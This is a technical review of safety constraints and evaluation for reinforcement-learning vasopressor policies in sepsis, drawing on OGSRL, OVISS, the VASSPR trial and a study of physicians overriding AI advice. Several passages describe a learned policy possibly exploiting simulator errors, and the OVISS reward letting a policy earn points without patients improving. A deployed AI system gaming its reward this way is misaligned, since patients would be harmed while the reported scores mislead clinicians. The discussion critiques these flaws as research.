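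The stepwise version comes closest to how a nurse adjusts a pump, and it rules out sudden dose changes, but it is slow in an emergency. If a patient's MAP falls to 40 mmHg on a dose of 0.05, the policy needs five decisions to reach 0.50. A version that allows steps of up to 0.2 needs three.

Zou and colleagues tested the stepwise versions only with a simpler reward, and scored each recommendation using the policy's own value estimates. The version with steps of up to 0.2 showed the largest gain over clinicians. But a policy recommends the treatment with the highest estimated value, so it would rarely score below clinicians on those same estimates.

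The gains in the table come from a modified form of importance sampling, which averages a patient's probability ratios instead of multiplying them. In the earlier example, the man who died had ratios of 0.6 and 0. Multiplying them gives him a weight of 0 and drops him from the estimate, while averaging them gives him a weight of 0.3 and keeps him in. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate no longer measures how patients would fare if every decision followed the new policy. Zou and colleagues also tried the usual multiplication and reported improvements similar in range to those in an earlier vasopressin study.

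The limit on norepinephrine did not keep the overall treatment close to clinical practice. Clinicians used vasopressin 38.8% of the time, while most of the policies recommended it 77% to 100% of the time. The norepinephrine limit can't be the only cause, because a policy that controlled vasopressin alone recommended it 79.8% of the time. The choice was also unstable across the stepwise policies, which recommended vasopressin 12.4% of the time with steps of up to 0.1 and 97.3% of the time with steps of up to 0.2.

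The researchers also excluded a norepinephrine dose of zero from the range, so the policy can lower the dose but never stop the drug. Physicians sometimes give more than the upper limit of 0.5. If those doses are entered as 0.5 in training, the data for 0.5 will include the outcomes of patients in the most severe shock, and the policy may learn to avoid that dose.

### A boundary around familiar patients and doses

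A series of ordinary doses can still bring a patient into a condition that is rare in the records. Yan and colleagues designed Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL) in 2025 to prevent this. The method identifies the combinations of patient state and dose that are common in the data, and limits how often the policy may go outside them.

To set the boundary, a program estimates how many recorded combinations lie near each point and picks a cutoff that leaves a small chosen share of them outside. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return $V_r$ under two kinds of limit:

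$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{outside}}(\pi) \le \epsilon_1,\quad V_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \le \epsilon_2$$

$V_{\text{outside}}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the boundary. $V_{\text{cost}}$ stands for two physiological costs, each with its own limit. One counts states with oxygen saturation below 92%, and the other counts states with urine output below 0.5 mL/kg/hour. Neither cost limits the vasopressor dose.

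The policy trains on simulated patients, whose next state comes from the most similar cases in MIMIC-III. Adding the boundary raised the share of steps in which the policy matched physicians from about 0.004% to 54.9%. It also reduced the average step-to-step change in vasopressor dose from more than 11 times that of physicians to the same as theirs. Adding the physiological limits to the boundary lowered the policy's return only slightly, from 112.3 to 111.0, compared with 73.5 for physicians.

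The guarantee starts from a limit on the expected number of steps outside the boundary. If that number is at most 0.05 per patient, at most 5% of patients can ever cross the boundary, because each patient who crosses adds at least one such step. To extend this to real patients, Yan and colleagues assume that the simulator is accurate inside the boundary and that no combination there is extremely rare. They call the second assumption strong. Their experiments also used a simpler boundary than the one in the proof.

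The printed theorem understates how much data the guarantee needs. It bounds the chance of a faulty boundary by $e^{-2N^2d}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded combinations and $d$ is a safety margin, but the proof gives $e^{-2Nd^2}$. For a margin of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the first bound requires 13 combinations and the second about 15,000. The database is large enough for either, but the proof also assumes the combinations are independent, and successive steps from one patient are not.

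A more practical weakness is that the 13 patient measurements leave out blood pressure, lactate and the current vasopressor dose. Two patients could have the same oxygen, urine and other recorded values while one has a MAP of 50 mmHg and the other a MAP of 100. If physicians gave 1.0 µg/kg/min to patients like the first, that dose is inside the boundary for the second as well. The guarantee concerns only how familiar a combination of measurements and dose is in the data, so a dose inside the boundary can still be dangerous at the patient's actual blood pressure.

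Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in mortality, from 6.32% under physicians' care to 1.38% under their policy. No patient was treated with this policy. The 1.38% is the share of simulated patients who reached a state labeled as death before the simulation ended. The policy had trained on a simulator of this kind, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The simulator also leaves out blood pressure, so low doses can appear to help when the patients who received them were only mildly ill.

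The limits in this study apply at four-hour steps, but a patient can deteriorate between them. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* addresses this by letting the policy choose when to reassess the patient and by tightening the limit at each assessment. If lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by 1.5 before the next assessment, the policy has to keep it below 7.0 at the current one. This protects the patient only if the model predicts the rise correctly.

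### Checking each recommendation before use

A filter changes a trained policy's recommendations without changing the policy itself. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy with penalties for breaking treatment rules, then added a filter that checks each decision against the rules before it takes effect. They counted a breach of any of four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines as a violation. The violation rate therefore measures departures from guidelines and can't be converted into a share of doses above 0.75.

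On ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from MIMIC-III, the policy trained with penalties broke the rules in 22.88% of its decisions, the lowest rate among the methods compared. The filter reduced this to 0.41%. The abstract gives the reduction as 97.2%, but these two rates imply 98.2%.

To do so, the filter changed about 21% of decisions. If stays last 13 steps and the changes are independent, about 95% of patients would have at least one decision changed. Patients' treatment then depends on both the policy and the filter, so researchers have to evaluate the two together. The 78.4% survival that Zhang and Mi report for the trained policy may not hold for the filtered one.

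The dose a filter substitutes matters as much as the limit it enforces. In the earlier example, the critic assigned higher values to higher doses, so the policy chose 2.0 µg/kg/min. If a filter forbids doses above 0.75 and picks the remaining dose with the highest value, it will pick 0.75 for every patient for whom the policy wrongly chose 2.0. This reduces the count of doses above 0.75 to zero without correcting the error that produced them.

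### A patient who needs 0.8

A fixed cap is easy to understand and test, and it works even when the learned values are badly wrong. Fang and colleagues object that it ignores differences in what patients tolerate. This objection is strong when software silently lowers the dose, but much weaker when a dose above the cap prompts a physician to review it.

A hypothetical patient in septic shock has a MAP of 58 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.70 µg/kg/min. She has received enough fluid. Her physician judges that she needs 0.80 µg/kg/min, and the policy recommends the same dose. For another patient, who has a MAP of 80 mmHg on 0.05 µg/kg/min, the policy recommends 0.80 µg/kg/min by mistake.

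| Safeguard | Patient with a MAP of 58 on 0.70 | Patient with a MAP of 80 on 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Action space ends at 0.50 | at most 0.50 | at most 0.50 |
| Software lowers the dose to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Physician reviews doses above 0.75 | 0.80, once approved | 0.05, if the physician refuses the increase |

The limit of 0.50 would cut the first patient's dose by at least 29% while her blood pressure is already too low, and the second patient could still receive ten times her current dose. Lowering the recommendation to 0.75 does little harm to the first patient but gives the second almost no protection. Only the review can lead to the right dose for both, because the physician can consider their blood pressures.

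For review to work, the screen must show the original recommendation and the reason for the alert. The pump should stay at its current rate until someone decides, since switching to zero or to the cap could be dangerous. The cap must also match the way the hospital records the drug. A limit of 0.50, set for norepinephrine base, would take effect at a base dose of 0.25 in a hospital that charts the bitartrate salt.

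Review takes staff time. If 20 patients each need six decisions a day, there are 120 decisions a day. Staff would have to review about nine of them if the policy exceeds 0.75 as often as the DDPG policy in Fang and colleagues' study, or about three at the physicians' rate of 2.27%. With a filter that sent 21% of decisions for review, they would have about 25 to review and might start approving them without much thought.

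Automatic blocking still makes sense for doses that nobody could have intended, such as the 189 µg/kg/min in the MIMIC-III data, because it doesn't require judging whether the patient might tolerate them. A hospital could therefore use a low threshold for review and a much higher one for blocking.

### What recent tests count as unsafe

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often measure safety by the patient's condition instead of the dose. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of simulated patients built from MIMIC-III. Its sepsis task rewards less organ failure, penalizes vasopressor use, and measures safety separately by lactate. A large, unnecessary dose would lower the reward but would not count as unsafe if lactate stayed low.

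The table applies several definitions to two invented patients. Patient A has a MAP of 100 mmHg on norepinephrine at 1.0 µg/kg/min, with lactate of 2 mmol/L, oxygen saturation of 97% and normal urine output. Patient B has a MAP of 50 on no vasopressor and little fluid, with lactate of 9, oxygen saturation of 90% and almost no urine.

| Study | What counts as unsafe | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
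| Fang and colleagues | dose above 0.75 | unsafe | safe |
| Wu and colleagues | top dose level with a MAP above 95, or almost no treatment with a MAP below 55 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Yan and colleagues | oxygen saturation below 92%, or urine output below 0.5 mL/kg/hour | safe | unsafe |
| *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL* | lactate above 8.5 mmol/L | safe | unsafe |

A policy that gives everyone large doses could score well on oxygen and lactate, and one that withholds the drug would never exceed the dose threshold. The physiological measures also depend on much besides vasopressors, so a bad value does not by itself show that the dose was wrong. Oxygen saturation may fall because of pneumonia, and lactate may stay high because the liver clears it slowly.

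Even with the same definition, the rate of unsafe decisions can vary with the denominator. In Festor and colleagues' data, physicians' overdoses at high blood pressure were 2.5% of the decisions made at high pressure but 0.30% of all decisions. Counting patients instead of decisions also changes the rate. If 1% of decisions are unsafe and the errors are independent, about 12% of patients with 13 decisions each will have at least one unsafe decision.

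Zhang and Mi's 0.41% and SepsisAgent's 0.14% don't show which system is more dangerous, because they measure different things. The 0.41% is the rate at which four guideline rules were broken on a simulated benchmark, and the 0.14% is the rate of extreme overdosing in recommendations for recorded MIMIC-IV stays. A fair ranking would run both systems on the same patients, apply every rule to each with the same denominator, and report how often each gave too little vasopressor.

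## Clinicians as the last check, and the trial evidence on earlier vasopressin

Sending high doses to a physician for review protects patients only if the physician recognizes a bad one. In the preprint *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors and a mannequin. The doctors stopped most of the dangerous advice, but also almost a third of the advice the researchers considered safe. Refusing unfamiliar advice helps the patient only if usual practice is better. For one common decision, when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, a learned rule and a randomized trial support different conclusions.

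### Six invented patients

The doctors came from a London hospital trust, and half had less than five years' experience in intensive care. Each doctor saw six simulated patients. They examined the mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed advice from what they believed was an AI tool that had done well on past records but had never been tested prospectively. The doctors prescribed again, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

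In fact the researchers had written all the advice. Each doctor received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. The table shows the safe and unsafe advice for each patient, with MAP estimated from the two blood-pressure readings on the monitor. Norepinephrine is in µg/kg/min and fluid in mL per hour.

| Patient | MAP (mmHg) | Current norepinephrine | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
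|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia | 54 | none | none, fluid 900 | none, fluid 40 |
| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 61 | none | 0.09, fluid 70 | 0.75, fluid 5 |
| Woman of 42, new infection after COVID-19 | 69 | low dose | 0.04, fluid 50 | 0.54, fluid 100 |
| Man of 63, perforated colon | 80 | 0.34 | 0.38, fluid 236 | none, fluid 20 |
| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 60 | 0.04 | 0.02, fluid 30 | 0.47, fluid 278 |
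| Man of 29, severe soft-tissue infection | 65 | 0.14 | 0.19, no fluid | 0.02, fluid 377 |

Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as extreme underdosing or overdosing, following their earlier work, and an independent panel of intensivists checked the scenarios. None of the six unsafe treatments breaks any of the four hazard rules from 2022. The three overdoses go to patients with a MAP between 60 and 69, but the rule against too much vasopressor applies only above 95. The man with pneumonia would get 40 mL of fluid an hour, just enough that the rule on untreated low pressure would not apply. Fang and colleagues count only doses above 0.75, so their count would leave out the dose of exactly 0.75. Clinicians can see that a dose of 0.47 is dangerous for a woman with leaking heart valves, but none of these rules covers heart valves.

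### What the doctors stopped

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as stopping one, the figure rises to 92%, which leaves about six of the 76 unstopped. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (65% against 25%). The preprint gives stopping rates of 79% for juniors and 83% for seniors. Two groups of equal size with those rates would average 81%, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.

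The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. That matters more in a hospital than in the experiment, because a usable system would give unsafe advice much less than a third of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. They would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 261 safe ones, so about three-quarters of their interventions would block safe advice, which may deny some patients a better treatment. The simulation also can't show whether doctors would stay as alert when unsafe advice is rare.

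Doctors were sometimes still influenced by advice they had stopped. On average, their own vasopressor prescriptions shifted by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Safe advice was presumably closer to what they had already chosen, so part of the difference comes from the study design. But 0.08 is more than a common starting dose. A doctor may refuse 0.75 for the woman with the urinary infection and still prescribe 0.20 instead of the planned 0.10. In that scenario, the doctors who changed their doses most also tended to ask for help, which is reassuring as long as a senior colleague is available.

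The screen offered four kinds of explanation for each recommendation. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (960 fixations on average, against 700), but they didn't look significantly more at the explanations. They also didn't go back to the chart or the patient to work out what was wrong. Festor and colleagues therefore question whether explanations protect against unsafe advice. The evidence is weak because the glasses worked for only 19 of the doctors and the experiment had no group without explanations.

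For one of the two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse argued against whatever the doctor had decided. When a doctor wanted to reject the advice, for example, the nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients. Of the 38 doctors, 36 held to their decision. The other two, both junior, switched to accepting the unsafe advice.

The experiment probably overstates how well doctors would catch bad advice in practice, because the researchers chose errors that most clinicians would recognize. Advice to give 0.30 to a patient who needs 0.15 would be harder to spot. The doctors also knew they were being watched. But the setting made the task harder in other ways, because many doctors found it odd to prescribe an exact rate instead of a blood-pressure target, and the doctors couldn't order an ultrasound of the heart or see how the patient responded. Their doses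 for the same patient varied widely even before they saw any advice.

### A rule that gives most patients vasopressin

This variation leaves room for a learned policy to do better, but only by departing from what some doctors do.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) proposed such a departure in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). They used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for deciding each hour whether a patient on norepinephrine should start vasopressin. The rule doesn't set the dose of either drug. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

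| In the 10,217 patients | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The two columns describe different groups of patients. Clinicians started vasopressin in 3,186 patients and the rule in 8,884, and many of the extra patients were probably less ill. The medians would therefore differ even if the rule never treated anyone earlier than clinicians did. In the Boston records, the rule's median start was at five hours, an hour later than the clinicians'.

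The rule may recommend vasopressin so readily partly because of its reward. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive-care clinicians, the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for each hour of survival. It also adds 3 points if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours, 1 if lactate falls, 1 if a low MAP recovers to 65 mmHg, and 1 if the norepinephrine dose falls.

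The algorithm can earn some of these points by recommending vasopressin, even if the patient gets no healthier. Suppose vasopressin lets a nurse lower norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.08. The version of SOFA then in use does not count vasopressin, so the patient's score falls by one when norepinephrine drops below 0.1. The algorithm gets 3 points for the lower SOFA score and 1 for the lower norepinephrine dose. If it checks every hour whether SOFA will be lower six hours later, it gets the 3 points six times for one lasting fall, and the total of 18 is almost enough to offset the penalty for a death.

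The Bottom Line also objects to this double counting and calls the weights arbitrary. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies there after 44 hours. The Bottom Line also notes that the training method had no penalty for actions that clinicians never took in a given state, a weakness that conservative Q-learning is meant to fix.

### Adjusting for who received vasopressin

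The rule scored 31 points more than clinicians under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The result that drew attention, though, was that the odds of dying in hospital were lower for hours when a patient's care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

Patients whose care matched the rule may already have differed from the others, so Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted each patient's record by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. An invented example shows the effect of this weighting. Care matches a rule for 80 of 100 gravely ill patients and 20 of 100 moderately ill patients. Matching the rule makes no difference to survival, and 60% of the gravely ill patients and 10% of the moderately ill patients die.

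| | Matching care | Other care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before weighting | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Weight for each gravely ill patient | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Weight for each moderately ill patient | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Deaths after weighting | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Weighting gives both columns the same mix of illness, which removes the false appearance that matching care is deadly. OVISS did this hour by hour, using many measurements at once. It could not adjust for the source of the infection, the timing of surgery or antibiotics to treat it, ultrasound findings or the state of the skin, because its data did not include them.

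To show how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be, the researchers reported an *E-value*. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and its inverse is 1.11, from which the formula gives the reported 1.46. A factor that made matching care 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by 1.46 could produce the whole association. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27, so a factor of that size would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain.

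Decisions to limit treatment could easily be that strong. If the rule recommends vasopressin for a dying patient whose physician has decided not to add it, every hour without the drug counts as a mismatch followed by death. The Bottom Line lists exclusions for missing laboratory values and repeat episodes of shock, but these would not remove such patients.

The association also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.79 to 1.11). When they added hospital characteristics to the Pennsylvania data, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). They call this result consistent, though the interval includes 1. They also ran two checks in which they expected no association, including one of whether matching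 care predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. Neither check found a significant association, but the intervals were wide.

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their learned rule with three simple ones, all of which did worse than clinicians. The simple rules started vasopressin when lactate rose above 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine rose above 0.7, or when MAP was low at least 12 hours into shock. Patients who meet these criteria are already seriously ill. None of the three rules was the obvious simple alternative to the learned rule, which is to start vasopressin early in everyone.

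Observational data can make following almost any sensible rule look beneficial. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't, and a difference remained after adjustment. Starting too early counted as a breach. New atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disturbance, occurred in nine of the 19 patients who started early (47.4%) and five of the 38 who started late or never (13.2%). De Nadal warns against inferring causation from these results. But OVISS relies on the same kind of comparison, and its rule often starts vasopressin below this protocol's threshold of 0.25.

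### Thirteen hospitals and two thresholds

A randomized trial can compare early with late vasopressin without measuring everything that influenced the physician. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe one such trial, VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital started with a randomly assigned strategy and switched to the other every month. Under the early strategy, the hospital told its staff to add vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached a norepinephrine equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min. Under the late strategy, it told them to wait until 0.4. The hospitals charted norepinephrine as base, so the thresholds can be compared with most American data without conversion.

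Each month, the trial set a default threshold for starting vasopressin, but clinicians could choose another threshold or skip the drug. Order forms and pop-up reminders made the default easy to follow, and nurses started vasopressin when a patient reached the threshold. The analysis kept every patient in the group assigned to the month their treatment began, regardless of what they later received.

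The results appeared in JAMA in October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Europa Press adds that other measures of recovery were also similar, but cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

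Although the trial found no significant difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 percentage points fewer deaths with early vasopressin to 2 points more, assuming two groups of about equal size and ignoring the clustering by hospital. The trial was planned to detect a reduction of 5.4 points, which now looks unlikely, but a reduction of 2 points remains possible.

The two strategies also differed less in practice than in design. Among the patients whose treatment was most likely to depend on the threshold, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. If 25 of every 100 such patients received the drug only because of the lower threshold, and it saved one in ten of them, mortality in the whole group would fall by 2.5 percentage points, which the trial could easily have failed to detect.

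### What VASSPR means for the learned rule

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, but the two studies made similar comparisons. In the trial, the median dose reached before vasopressin started was 0.14 under the early strategy and 0.34 under the late one. In OVISS, it was 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for clinicians. If the rule's advantage came from starting vasopressin sooner in patients generally, VASSPR should have shown some of it. Applying the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 to a mortality of 33.0% would give about 28.5%, a slightly larger drop than the trial's rough interval allows. This comparison is loose because the OVISS figure refers to hours when care matched the rule, and the trial changed the treatment of only some patients.

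VASSPR also weakens a supporting argument that Kalimouttou and colleagues draw from VASST, an older trial. According to NEJM Clinician, 778 patients in VASST received either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine. Vasopressin seemed to help those with less severe shock, but the evidence that its effect differed by severity was weak (P = 0.10). That possible difference was one of the reasons for running VASSPR, in which a strategy of starting vasopressin in less severe shock produced no clear benefit.

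Defenders of the learned rule can argue that a fixed threshold treats all patients alike. Early vasopressin might save four of every 100 patients with very relaxed blood vessels but kill four of every 100 with weak hearts, because it narrows the vessels and makes the heart work harder. A trial with equal numbers of each would find no difference, but a rule that could tell them apart would save lives. The slight excess of cardiogenic shock in VASSPR gives this argument some support.

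The OVISS rule probably could not tell them apart. It was trained without heart ultrasound data and relied mainly on time since shock began, SOFA, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. It also gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so any individual benefit would have to come mostly from choosing the right hour. That may be possible, but VASSPR removes the easiest explanation for the OVISS result, so the case for the rule now depends on a benefit from individual timing that no one has demonstrated in patients.

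### Testing a learned rule at the bedside

Kalimouttou and colleagues used only stored records and say that bedside use would need randomized trials first. Clinicians who reviewed the study mostly agreed. In a summary for practicing doctors, Lesnick calls the study interesting but not practice-changing. The Bottom Line's review is more enthusiastic and calls for a trial in which a human checks each decision, preferably with a newer learning method.

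The software for such a trial partly exists. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot in which the electronic health record randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin and prompts the physician when it is due. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients to Early or Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists the norepinephrine doses at which vasopressin is added as 10 to 20 µg/min in the early group and 20 to 35 µg/min in the standard group, or about 0.14 to 0.29 and 0.29 to 0.50 µg/kg/min in a 70 kg patient. The pilot began in April 2025 with a target of 300 patients. Its prompts follow fixed dose ranges, so it does not test a learned policy, but a hospital could use the same system to randomize patients between a fixed threshold and a learned rule.

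Showing a difference in deaths would take far more than 300 patients. To detect a fall in mortality from 33% to 31% with 80% power, a simple trial needs about 17,000 patients, over four times as many as VASSPR enrolled. If doctors refuse some of the advice, as they refused 29% of the safe advice in the simulation, the difference between the groups shrinks and the trial needs even more patients.

A much smaller study could measure how the system's recommendations affect the dose patients receive. It would record each recommendation, the physician's decision before and after seeing it, and the rate at which the pump then ran. For the first few hundred patients, the system could hide its recommendations so that researchers could check for dangerous ones before physicians saw any.
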